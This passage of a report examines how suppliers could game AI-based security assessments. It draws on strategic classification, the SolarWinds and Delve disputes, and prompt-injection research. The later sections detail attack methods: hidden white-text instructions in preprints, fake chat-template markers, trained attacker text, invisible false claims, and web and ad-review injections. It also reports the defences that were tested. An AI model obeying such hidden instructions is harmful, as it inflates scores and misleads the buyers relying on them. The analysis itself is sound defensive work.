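The study measured tone, not false statements, so it supports only a limited prediction about security assessments. Marlpit has more freedom than a listed company, because a misleading annual report can lead to shareholder lawsuits and a trust page is less risky, but it has fewer people to work on its wording. A cheerful tone would help Marlpit little if the assessment checks specific criteria, but it could matter more if a model gives an overall impression.

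### Filings written for language models

More recent accounts concern investors who use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. It doesn't name any of these companies or give any measurements.

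The article describes a class exercise by Bradford Levy, who teaches at the University of Chicago. Students rearrange a company's filing to try to get a more favourable response from a language model. They may move paragraphs and whole sections but may not rewrite anything. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. Marlpit could use the same method on its security policy, moving the sentence about slow patching to page 30 while keeping every sentence true. An assessor that extracts claims one by one, as UNU's tool does, should be less vulnerable than one that summarises the whole policy at once, but Levy's exercise did not test this.

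Companies can already get advice on writing for machine readers. One example is DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of financial reporting services. It shows that there is a market for the advice, but not that the advice works. AI tools may also put pressure on companies. Center On Executive Compensation's *AI Writes the Disclosure, Reads the Disclosure, then Votes on the Disclosure* summarises research by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University, who argues that the tools do this by flagging vague or evasive language.

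Other companies may respond by publishing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a theoretical model in which AI reads disclosures well but sometimes invents things, and predicts that companies will withhold more information. Invented statements can hide a company's silence. Readers who know that an AI may have made up good news also give the company less credit for it, so moderately good news is no longer worth publishing. If this is right, an assessor known to make mistakes would receive less evidence from the companies it scores.

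*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared SEC filings from 2017 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. Passages about AI grew about sixfold, while passages that reported actual use of AI grew about threefold, so the share that reported use fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. Companies may have written the extra passages for human investors, so this does not show that they were writing for machines. It does show how wrong a program could be if it measured activity by counting mentions, and a security assessor that counted mentions of encryption or testing would have the same problem. The study used a language model to sort the passages, then checked a sample. Correcting the model's errors raised the share that reported use by nearly five percentage points, so even a model that is asked about substance can misjudge it.

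### When a change is worth its cost

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The second, called Contestant, sees the rule and may change a feature at a cost. Contestant makes the change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and

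cost of the change < gain from acceptance.

For example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books at home, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The same reasoning shows which parts of a security score stay informative. In an invented example, 100 hosting firms, half secure and half weak, want a contract worth £20,000 in profit. The buyer considers two features. The first is a web page promising prompt patching, which any firm can write for £1,000. The second is a clean patching record over a year of outside scans. A secure firm without this record would spend £5,000 fixing the few systems it had left unpatched, while a weak firm would spend £60,000 on new staff and tools.

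| | Page promising prompt patching | Clean patching record |
|---|---|---|
| Secure firms with the feature before the rule | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Weak firms with the feature before the rule | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Chance that a firm with the feature is secure | 45 ÷ 55 = 82% | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% |
| Secure firms with the feature after the rule | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Weak firms with the feature after the rule | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
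| Chance that a firm with the feature is secure | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 50 ÷ 55 = 91% |

Before the buyer announces the rule, the page and the record are both good evidence that a firm is secure. Afterwards every firm writes the page, because it costs £1,000 and could win them £20,000. A firm with the page then has a one in two chance of being secure, the same as any other firm. The record would cost a weak firm £60,000, which is more than it could win, so the record still separates secure firms from weak ones. It becomes slightly better evidence, because the secure firms that lacked it deal with their stragglers. If the buyer gives one point for each feature, every firm gets the point for the page, and scores differ only because of the record.

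The relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to obtain the feature. If a weak firm can move its unpatched servers to a subsidiary with an unrelated name for £8,000, and the scanner misses the connection, a clean record costs £8,000 instead of £60,000. Weak firms will then buy it, and the record becomes as useless as the page. A scan is therefore no harder to fake than its list of addresses. Website-based scoring has the same weakness wherever a firm can cheaply swap one visible technology for another.

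Language models are probably making written features even easier to produce. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor relations staff already used AI in their work. A model can draft a patching policy in minutes, but somebody still has to install the patches and deal with any problems they cause.

### Raising the bar or hiding the rule

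Hardt and colleagues show that whoever sets a scoring rule can sometimes allow for gaming in advance. Suppose a school wants to admit children whose homes originally had at least 100 books, a book costs £5 and a place is worth £200 to the parents. Parents will buy up to 39 books, because 40 would cost the full £200. If the school requires 139 books, a family with 100 buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 40 and does not try. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but families with 100 to 138 books must buy books they don't need.

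In experiments on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a method based on this idea did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. The researchers had to estimate how hard gaming was for the spammers, and the method still worked when those estimates were somewhat wrong. But the method only works with features that vary by degree. If a security checklist only records whether a policy page exists, the buyer can't require more of the same feature. The buyer has to ask for something else or make false claims riskier, for example through random audits.

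Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Secrecy would also conflict with the Chamber of Commerce's principles, under which a rated organisation may see the data behind changes in its rating. A company could still test drafts on similar software, as some investor relations departments already do, according to press reports cited by Cao and colleagues.

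### Changes that are real improvements

Companies that adapt to a score are not always gaming it. Cao and colleagues call it harmless or even welcome when a company makes its reports easier for software to read. The investor gets the same facts with fewer errors. Marlpit is also not cheating when it patches its public servers to improve its scan results, because attackers scan the same servers. In 2017, thieves stole data on 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, which had failed to patch a web server, according to Krebs on Security. An expired certificate had also disabled the tool meant to detect the stolen data leaving the network. A company that fixed such faults only to improve its rating would still have been safer.

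The basic model of strategic classification leaves out real improvement. Jury is scored on how well it classifies Contestant as he was before he changed anything, so accepting a firm because it had improved would count as a mistake. That makes sense for books in an attic, which do nothing for a child's abilities, but not for a firm that now patches within a week. A clinic choosing a hosting firm cares how well the firm will protect its records, whatever the firm's reason for improving.

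Even so, a real repair may improve security less than the rise in the score implies. In the BitSight data, organisations with clean certificates had fewer infections, which the researchers attributed to greater care in general. If Marlpit automates certificate renewal, it fixes that problem, but there is no reason to expect 14% fewer infections. The buyer also loses expired certificates as a clue to whether Marlpit is careless about its other systems.

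## False security claims in public: SolarWinds and Delve

A company can also raise its score by publishing false claims about its security, which requires no knowledge of the assessor's model and no work on the company's servers. Two public disputes concern claims of this kind. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over a page on its website, and an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of supplying worthless ones. There is no known ruling in either dispute on whether the claims were false. Both disputes concern the kinds of document that an AI-based assessor reads, but neither is known to involve such an assessor, so they give no success rate for false claims.

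### The SolarWinds Security Statement

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. Timothy Brown took charge of its security in July 2017. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the company was losing business at the time because it had no public security policies to reassure customers. SolarWinds then posted a Security Statement on its website.

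In the statement, SolarWinds claimed that its password policy covered "all applicable information systems, applications, and databases" and that it enforced complex passwords. It also claimed to set access to sensitive data on a "least privilege necessary basis", meaning each person gets only the access their job requires. SolarWinds also described network monitoring and a secure development lifecycle, in which software is tested for security as it is built.

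In December 2020, a customer discovered that intruders had planted malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' flagship product. SolarWinds had delivered the infected versions to more than 18,000 customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security and playing down known risks.

The SEC compared the public page with internal documents. A June 2017 presentation warned of an "unnecessary level of risk" because too many accounts had administrator rights. In June 2018, an engineer reported that people could connect to the company's private network from devices SolarWinds did not manage, and the SEC alleged that the intruders got in this way in January 2019. In a presentation he prepared in August 2019, Brown described access to critical systems as "inappropriate". The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds had repeatedly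 failed to enforce strong passwords on all its systems.

In January 2018, senior managers at SolarWinds received an email about the development lifecycle. The sender had heard that the company did not follow some of the practices described on its public security page, and proposed to start introducing them that year. According to the SEC, the company left the page unchanged and hoped to make it true later.

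### How the case ended

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims on 18 July 2024. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, explains his reasons. Engelmayer considered the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts "corporate puffery", meaning praise too vague to support a fraud claim. He found that the SEC relied on hindsight when it criticised what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack. He also held that the accounting controls law the SEC had used covers financial transactions, not defences against hackers.

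The judge let only the claims about access controls and passwords in the Security Statement go forward. Anyone could read the page, so he counted it as part of the information available to investors, even though SolarWinds had written it for customers. He also held that the SEC had described practices that differed materially from what the company said. At this stage of a US lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling did not establish that the page was false.

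Later evidence favoured SolarWinds more than the complaint had suggested. In a joint statement of undisputed facts in 2025, the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had enforced password complexity, assigned access according to people's roles, and run the tests described under the development lifecycle. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) reports that SolarWinds asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the SEC now admitted the company had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies". That is the company's reading of the joint statement. The SEC still opposed the request in June 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*.

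Both sides could have been partly right. Suppose Marlpit states that it enforces complex passwords on all its systems, but it does so on only 190 of 200. Marlpit can truthfully say that it routinely follows the policy, but a regulator would be right that the statement is false for ten systems, and an intruder may need only one of them. A trial would have had to examine how large the gap at SolarWinds was and whether it mattered to investors.

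The SEC would also have had to prove that SolarWinds and Brown deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* says this would have been particularly hard, because Brown had not drafted the page and SolarWinds had published it nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November 2025, the SEC agreed to dismiss the remaining claims with prejudice, which means it cannot bring them again. It described this as an exercise of its discretion that "does not necessarily reflect" its position on other cases, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. Neither side admitted wrongdoing. The case ended without a trial or a ruling on SolarWinds' request, so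 no court decided whether the claims about access controls and passwords were true.

A model that searches for SolarWinds's past incidents today may find the complaint, with its embarrassing emails, but miss the brief notice of dismissal. If it treated the allegations as findings, it would mark the company down for a fraud that nobody proved. A model that did find the notice could still be wrong if it took the dismissal as proof that the page had been accurate.

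### What a model could have noticed on the page

A model that read the Security Statement in 2019 would have had little reason to doubt it, because the claims and their wording were ordinary. An external scan cannot count administrator accounts or show whether staff use strong passwords on internal systems. The emails and presentations that contradicted the statement became widely known through the lawsuit.

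Other public documents would not have helped an assessor much. In its filings, SolarWinds listed cyberattacks alongside natural disasters, fire and power loss, in terms that the SEC called generic and hypothetical. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the company also told investors its systems were "vulnerable" to attackers working for foreign states. A careful company with good security might write the same. The press reported only after the attack that insiders had warned about weaknesses for years.

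A model could have noticed that the page offered little to check. The passages that the SEC quoted give no test dates, no share of systems covered and no name of an outside tester. The word "applicable" also left SolarWinds to decide which systems the password policy covered. An assessor could have recorded the claims as unverified and asked for the missing details. This would have limited how much an unsupported sentence could add to the score, though it would not have exposed a falsehood. UNU's tool partly does the opposite, because it gives a claim extra confidence for appearing on the supplier's own domain.

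### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and meet other standards. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it promised to use AI to get customers through the process in days instead of months. In March 2026, a pseudonymous author published a post on the newsletter site Substack, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accusing the company of faking the results. The author claims to work for a Delve customer and to have pooled notes with people at other customers. The post is the source of the allegations, and later news reports mostly repeat it.

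The author began to investigate after a few hundred customers were told by email that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), a second-hand account on an Italian news site, says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Only the customer's name, logo and signature reportedly differed. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) adds that the reports contained the same grammatical errors, and describes the leaked files as drafts.

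DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that audit firms then signed the reports without checking them. More than 99% of Delve's customers over six months allegedly used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient. Delve presented its auditors as US firms, but according to the post they operated from India through US shell companies. The post also describes pre-filled forms, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, which customers could either accept with a click or replace by doing most of the work by hand.

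The allegations about trust pages matter most for an assessor that reads the public web. According to DeepDelver, a new customer could publish a complete trust page before starting any security work. The page for the author's own company listed a penetration test, data recovery exercises and repairs to known vulnerabilities, none of which had happened. More than half of the listed measures were allegedly missing, and the list was the same before and after the company went through the process.

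If this account is accurate, the customers were partly responsible. The author admits that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week, and that the trust page helped it close deals.

### Delve's denial

Delve rejects the accusations and says it does not issue compliance reports. According to Delve's account, as reported by Blasting News, its platform collects information for independent, licensed auditors, who alone write the final reports and opinions, and customers choose their auditor. Delve also says that its templates help customers document their own processes and are not ready-made evidence.

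The company addressed the repetition in a blog post on 20 March 2026. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued that some overlap between reports is normal because most modern compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It called its templates "starting points only" and said that customers must review, change and finalise their own material.

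The founders went further in a video on 3 April, calling the episode "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and part of a coordinated smear campaign, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Kaushik said the posts combined invented claims, selectively chosen screenshots and data taken out of context.

Parts of this reply are plausible. Companies that adopt the same controls will describe them in the same words. Shared grammatical errors show that the reports have a common origin, which Delve's templates would explain without any fraud. If the leaked files were drafts, customers and auditors may also have changed them before they became final. The reply does less to explain why a trust page would list a penetration test that a customer never had. DeepDelver likewise complained that Delve had not answered the allegations about trust pages and Indian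 auditors.

Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, removed Delve. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, took down an article praising the company. Investors may distance themselves from a company to protect their own reputation, whether or not an accusation is true. Searches found no lawsuit, criminal charge or government action against Delve, though some may exist.

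### A company's own claim and a corrupted attestation

Readers could see that SolarWinds had written the Security Statement and allow for the company's interest. A SOC 2 report deserves more trust because an outside auditor has tested what the company says. Under the professional rules that DeepDelver cites, the auditor must independently design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion. A firm that helps put the controls in place cannot also attest that they work.

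If Delve wrote the conclusions and auditors only signed them, the result was a corrupted attestation, which looks like independent evidence but contains only what the company or its software provider chose to claim. An assessor reading a single report has little defence against this, because it generally has good reason to trust auditors. Asking the supplier may not help either, because a supplier that left everything to the platform might sincerely believe that an auditor had tested its controls.

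A small number of bad auditors can do a lot of damage. Suppose honest auditors give a clean report to 90% of secure companies and 10% of weak ones. A clean report is then nine times as common among secure companies as among weak ones. Now suppose that one auditor in ten signs everything, and that companies end up with an auditor at random. The share of weak companies with a clean report rises to

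0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%,

while the share of secure companies with one rises only to 91%. A clean report is now less than five times as common among secure companies. But companies choose their auditors, so the real effect could be worse. If every weak company finds an auditor who signs everything, all of them get clean reports, and the report no longer helps the buyer tell the two groups apart.

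Price matters here for the same reason as in strategic classification. DeepDelver's company received an opening offer of $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually paid $6,000, which also covered a second certification and a penetration test. Software can make real audits cheaper, so a low price alone does not prove that anything is wrong. But if a weak company can buy a clean report for that sum without improving its security, the report has the same problem as a web page promising prompt patching.

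Documents from one platform can also appear to support each other. If Marlpit's policies, trust page and audit report all came from the same template, all three would include the claim that Marlpit tests its backups, even if nobody had ever tested them. An assessor that treated them as three independent confirmations would be wrong, because they share one source.

### Comparing documents across vendors

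A single Delve report could look like any other SOC 2 report. The repetition became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of them after a leak. Buyers can rarely make this comparison, because suppliers usually share their reports in confidence and a buyer receives only those of its own suppliers. Insurers, rating firms and companies that process documents for many buyers are better placed to compare reports routinely, if their contracts allow.

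To compare two reports, software removes the company names, divides each report into short passages and counts the passages they share. It gives less weight to passages that appear in nearly every report, such as standard descriptions of controls. The other passages should describe how one company's systems fit together, which records the auditor examined and what went wrong during the period, so two unrelated companies have little reason to share them.

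The choice of passages makes a large difference to how much the repetition proves. In an invented example, 5% of the reports from a group of compliance platforms are shams. All the shams contain a standard list of controls, but so do 90% of the honest reports. Finding the list raises the chance that a report is a sham only from 5% to 5.5%. Suppose instead that the description of the company's own systems matches another company's. This happens with 90% of shams and 5% of honest reports, for instance because a careless customer left the template unchanged. The chance of a sham is then

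(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

Despite this striking match, there is still about an even chance that the report is honest. An assessor that gave such a supplier no credit would often impose a false penalty, marking down an honest organisation after mistaking its material for manipulation. This could easily happen to a small company that used standard templates and followed them. It would be better to ask for evidence that a template cannot supply, such as the dated records behind one of the tests.

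The results can be compared as well as the wording. Over the months that a Type II report covers, staff forget tasks and systems fail. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, argues that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should prompt scrutiny. Suppose 90% of honest companies have no incident to report in a given period. The chance that 100 of them, chosen independently, all have none is

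0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000. If the true share is 99%, the chance is 37%, and a perfect record across 100 reports would be unremarkable. The comparison therefore depends on knowing how often other auditors report incidents at similar companies. It also makes more sense to group the reports by auditor than by supplier, since one audit firm's habits affect all its clients.

Trust pages are public, so an assessor can compare them without a leak. If Marlpit and forty unrelated companies list the same measures in the same order, the list probably came with their software. Archived copies can also show whether a page appeared, already complete, on the day a company joined a platform and has not changed since. That pattern fits DeepDelver's description, but it also fits an honest company whose security was good from the start, so the assessor would again need to ask for evidence.

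Identical wording may not remain a useful sign of sham reports for long. A language model can easily reword each report, and producers have a reason to do this once buyers start comparing them. Unnaturally clean results are harder to hide, because the producer would have to invent believable failures when its customers are paying for a report without any. Checking a certificate with its issuer would not expose a corrupted attestation, because the audit firm would confirm that it had signed the report.

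None of this would have helped much with SolarWinds, because the evidence against its Security Statement was in the company's own records. The statement could have been inaccurate even if it was entirely unlike other companies' pages.

### Legal liability for false claims

The 2024 SolarWinds ruling means that a security page written for customers can become the basis of a fraud case against a company with public shareholders. But the judge distinguished puffery from specific claims, which makes a vague boast safer in court than a precise statement. In the CIS Controls study, the models also gave a low risk rating to a vague assurance about penetration testing. A company that stays vague may therefore reduce its legal exposure without losing much of its score.

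Using internal emails as evidence may also discourage candour. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who advise companies on such matters, report that many companies worried the case would make security teams less willing to look for weaknesses. They expect the SEC to concentrate on serious misstatements that harm investors, but note that state and foreign regulators, shareholders and customers can still sue, and that a later administration could change the SEC's priorities again. Since December 2023, listed companies have also had to report serious cyber incidents promptly and describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. An assessor can compare those filings with a company's trust page, but a small private firm such as Marlpit does not have to file them.

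Consumer protection law applies to companies without public shareholders. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes two lawsuits announced on 23 November 2026. The states are suing SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. The statements Oregon challenges include user terms, a social media post by Elon Musk and a model card (a technical document describing an AI model and its safeguards).

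Virginia bases its whole case on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also objects to the product's design. The companies can contest the allegations, and a spokesperson said they act against accounts and notify law enforcement when users try to defeat the safeguards. Oregon claims in its complaint that xAI's entire safety organisation had only two or three people before the launch of an image product. That claim calls for caution, because the newspaper story cited in the complaint describes a narrower team of that size.

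The suits show that state officials are willing to treat published safety documents as promises to the public. It is unclear whether the same laws would protect a chain of clinics that relied on a hosting firm's trust page, since the states are suing on behalf of consumers. The penalties may also be too low to deter false claims. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia up to $2,500, though Oregon wants the court to count every misrepresentation separately. If Marlpit faced a £25,000 fine for one false sentence and had a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be £1,250, far less than the £20,000 profit it could make from a contract won with that sentence.

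## Text that only the machine reads: hidden instructions and cloaking

Anyone can read a false claim on a trust page, including former employees who know it is false. A company can avoid this scrutiny by putting text where only software will read it, or by sending automated visitors a different page. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from scientific publishing, where some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers for AI models that might review them.

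### Hidden instructions in preprints

Scientific conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably read, and some reviewers are suspected of uploading papers to a chatbot and submitting much of what it writes. Several conferences forbid this. In June 2025, hidden instructions were found in some preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes one instruction, printed in white at the end of a paper, that told the model to write only a positive review.

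Collu and colleagues tested the five known versions on GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. They added these instructions to two papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had rejected, and requested reviews in four ways, ten times each. The ratings did not measurably change. The researchers suspect that the instructions failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request. The ratings also had little room to rise, since GPT-4o had given the same two papers averages of 8.3 and 8 out of 10 in an earlier trial without hidden text.

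The researchers then wrote stronger instructions, worded like a preference the reviewer might have added. The instructions also imitated the markers that chat software uses to separate a user's message from an uploaded file. On 26 rejected papers, the better of two versions raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79.

The imitation markers made a large difference. In a related test, the hidden text told the model to use unusual characters in its review, so that an author could later prove the reviewer had used a chatbot. On two papers, this worked at least 90% of the time with the markers and 5% of the time or less without them. The markers that worked differed between models, so an attacker has to know or guess something about the model.

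### Larger effects on other reviewers

Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, had more success with simple instructions. They inserted sentences into 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, telling the reviewer to ignore weaknesses and raise the scores. The average rating from five AI reviewers rose from 5.72 to 7.33. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave the lowest ratings of the five before the change and the highest after it, an increase of 4.26 points.

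They then trained a small language model to write 8 to 12 sentences to insert into each paper, rewarding it according to how much the text raised the paper's rating from DeepReviewer, an open reviewing model. The text also worked on commercial models not used in the training. Marlpit could therefore benefit from testing its drafts even on a different model from the clinics'.

| Experiment | AI reviewer | Papers | Normal rating | Rating with injected text |
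|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues, best version | GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 |
| | o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 8.19 |
| Xin and colleagues, simple instructions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 5.55 | 7.01 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100 | 4.23 | 8.49 |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 6.76 | 8.17 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 6.68 | 7.28 |
| | DeepReviewer | 100 | 5.38 | 5.69 |
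| Xin and colleagues, trained attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 5.28 | 7.54 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 300 | 5.24 | 7.41 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 300 | 5.56 | 6.17 |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released successors to all their models in the table, so the figures may not hold for an assessor built on a current model. But newer models are not reliably safer. The trained attacker raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's ratings almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

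The injected text raised GPT-5.4's scores less, by 0.61 points, but this still led it to accept more papers that the conference had rejected. It accepted 32.7% of them without injected text and 51.6% with it. For the two Gemini models, the share rose from under 25% to over 84%. A small rise in score matters most when many papers are close to the acceptance line, just as one extra criterion could move Marlpit into a higher band.

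Some AI reviewers are already so lenient that hidden instructions could do little to raise their ratings. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Human reviewers gave positive ratings 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini rated 54% of the papers positively and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, although the prompt stated that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions.

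A short instruction to give high scores led both models to rate 100% of papers positively. Gemini's rate was already close to 100% without it, so an instruction to give low scores is a better test of that model. With that instruction, both models rated no papers positively.

Versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 barely reacted to either instruction, but they also gave ratings that did not exist on the form in 56% to 70% of their reviews. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. If so, choosing a less capable model would not solve the problem for a buyer, because the model would also follow the buyer's instructions less well. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the instruction came directly before the paper in the message, where a model could reasonably take it for the reviewer's own words.

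Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, collected reviews of 20 ICLR manuscripts from ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro. When the manuscripts contained hidden instructions, most recommendations were "weak accept". The researchers report no ratings for the unaltered papers, so it is unclear how much the hidden text affected the recommendations, and the study adds less than its use of newer models might suggest.

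### Training a reviewer to resist

Xin and colleagues also tried to make DeepReviewer more resistant by training the attacking model and the reviewer in turn, teaching the reviewer to give an altered paper the same review as the original. Without an attack, DeepReviewer had accepted 30.1% of the papers it should have rejected. Injected text raised this to 48.3%, and the training brought it down to 38.2%, undoing a little over half of the increase. Against a larger attacking model, the training undid about 40% of the increase. Assessors that use a closed model from a company such as OpenAI can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal weights.

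They compared this with PromptGuard 2, a small program that looks for injected text, and rejected any paper in which it flagged a section. Only 10.6% of the papers that deserved rejection got through, but this method also rejected 88.1% of those that deserved acceptance, which the researchers call over-blocking. However, the papers tested were under attack, so the program may often have been right that a good paper contained injected text. The 88.1% figure therefore doesn't show how many honest suppliers such a program would flag.

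DeepReviewer rates each paper four times, and the attack also made these ratings more alike. In 140 papers on which the trained defence later succeeded, the attack cut the ratings' standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.09. In at least half of these papers, all four ratings were identical. Asking one model several times and averaging the answers is therefore weak protection. Unusual agreement could serve as a warning, though a model's answers may also agree because the evidence is clear.

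### From papers to supplier documents

Marlpit could hide text in a security policy much as the authors hid it in their papers, and the clinics' staff could open the file and see nothing odd. Concealment therefore mainly raises the chance that a human reviewer lets a manipulated score through. Hiding text in a SOC 2 report is riskier, because Marlpit would be altering an auditor's document and the auditor has a clean copy.

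The scoring is less similar. The AI reviewers gave an overall rating, which a general instruction can raise directly. UNU's tool counts verified criteria and attaches a quotation to each claim, so an instruction to be generous may have less effect. But hidden text can also supply the quotation. Suppose Marlpit's page contains an invisible sentence falsely saying that an outside firm tests its backups every quarter. This is evidence manipulation, because the sentence makes a false claim rather than giving an instruction. Employees and customers who know the claim is false won't see it, as they could if it were visible. If somebody does find it, however, Marlpit will struggle to explain it as carelessness.

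A filter that looks for instructions may miss such a sentence. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested instructions and planted content on models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, which is similar to a judgement most assessors have to make. English instructions raised the share of passages that the model GPT-OSS-20B overrated from 22% to 69%, and a filter that uses a model to remove injected text brought it down to 25%. The filter was weaker against irrelevant text written to look natural, with which another model, Qwen3-32B, still overrated up to 35% of passages, compared with 26% without tampering. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate content, which in a security assessment could lower an honest supplier's score.

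### Hidden instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common injected instructions are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, about one in 87,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and instructions inside images.

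The researchers found further cases through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to make a model produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data, and 3,100 to expose automated visitors.

Only 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Of these, 502 were demands for positive reviews, and 48 promoted a job candidate to software that screens applications. The job candidates are closest to Marlpit's position, since they stand to gain from the judgement. The researchers list no instructions aimed at supplier assessments, but they found some injected text in security contact files, the kind of file that Marlpit added and then ignored.

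About 87% of the cases were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. The rest used methods such as tiny type, faint colours or another element covering the text. The researchers counted text as invisible if its contrast fell below a threshold from accessibility guidelines, so a few of these passages may have been just hard to read. In archived copies from a year earlier, 65.8% of the pages already contained an injection.

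To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, such as its colour or its position in a comment. For small models, the rate on plain text reached 8%. With the page's code included, the overall rate was 1.1%, partly because many pages were too long for some models to process.

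These rates are far lower than the peer-review results might suggest. Hidden text also had little success in SearchGEO, a set of experiments on search agents. Many of the instructions on the web were for something unrelated to the task, such as listing random numbers, and a summary has no score to inflate. In the successful peer-review attacks, the instructions were to make the review that the model was already writing more favourable. The overall rate on the web is therefore a poor guide to how much a carefully written passage could influence a security assessment.

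Injected instructions may be getting more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a Google study that drew on 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### A page written for an advertisement checker

At least one page has reportedly been written to get past an automated reviewer. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the team's first observed case of "AI-based ad review evasion". VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and says Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for building such text.

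AI Productivity, a secondary source, reports that in December 2025 a website selling military glasses with fake discounts contained 24 injection attempts aimed at software that screens advertisements. It also claims that the attack defeated a commercial system. That claim needs confirmation from whoever ran the system, because the text on the page shows only what its author wanted the system to do.

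The case still resembles a security assessment more closely than most injected text on the web does. The advertiser wrote the page under review and stood to profit from its approval, as a supplier would. But a fraudulent advertiser can abandon a website once someone exposes it, while Marlpit would have to explain the hidden text to its customers.

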